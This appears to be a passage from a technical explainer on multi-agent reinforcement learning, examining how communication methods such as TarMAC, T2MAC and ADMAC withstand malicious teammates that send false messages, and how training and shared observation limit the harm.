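Attention reduces a bad teammate's influence only if harmful messages lose weight because they are harmful. In TarMAC they don't, because a message's weight doesn't depend on its value. In Mitchell and colleagues' method, the weights depend on what other agents report, so a larger lie gets less weight. Savcı's free-riders fall between these two cases, because they lost some of the resource when they changed their keys.

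Training with liars can't teach receivers to tell true messages from false ones if the messages have identical keys. Suppose that TarMAC's cars trained with a malicious car in every episode, and that at every step it sent the key honest cars use to warn of oncoming traffic. If the honest cars together sent that key once in 20 steps, about 95% of the warnings would be false. Any query gives identical keys the same score, so attention couldn't separate the true warnings from the false ones. The receivers could at best learn to give all warnings little attention, so the attacker would still have made the honest cars' warnings ineffective.

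Evidence can work without training against attackers. Mitchell and colleagues fitted their model only to honest observations, and it still stopped the naive and cautious attackers. Training against attackers matters more when a network has to learn how to use the evidence, as in ADMAC, and those attackers then need to adapt to the network's current defences.

Training can also reduce the harm a successful lie does. Ma and colleagues retrained T2MAC against an adversary that cut its most important links but never sent a false message. T2MAC's win rate in StarCraft under the learned attack rose from 27.8% to 60.4%, still well below its 83.7% without an attack. The retraining gave agents practice at managing without any particular teammate, so a bad one could do less harm.

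How well a team can meet the condition depends on what its members can see. If a car can't see the road and has only conflicting reports from two equally trusted teammates, it has no basis for choosing between them. To outvote one malicious teammate, it needs two honest ones that can see the same stretch of road, and a team that spreads out to cover as much ground as possible often won't have a second.
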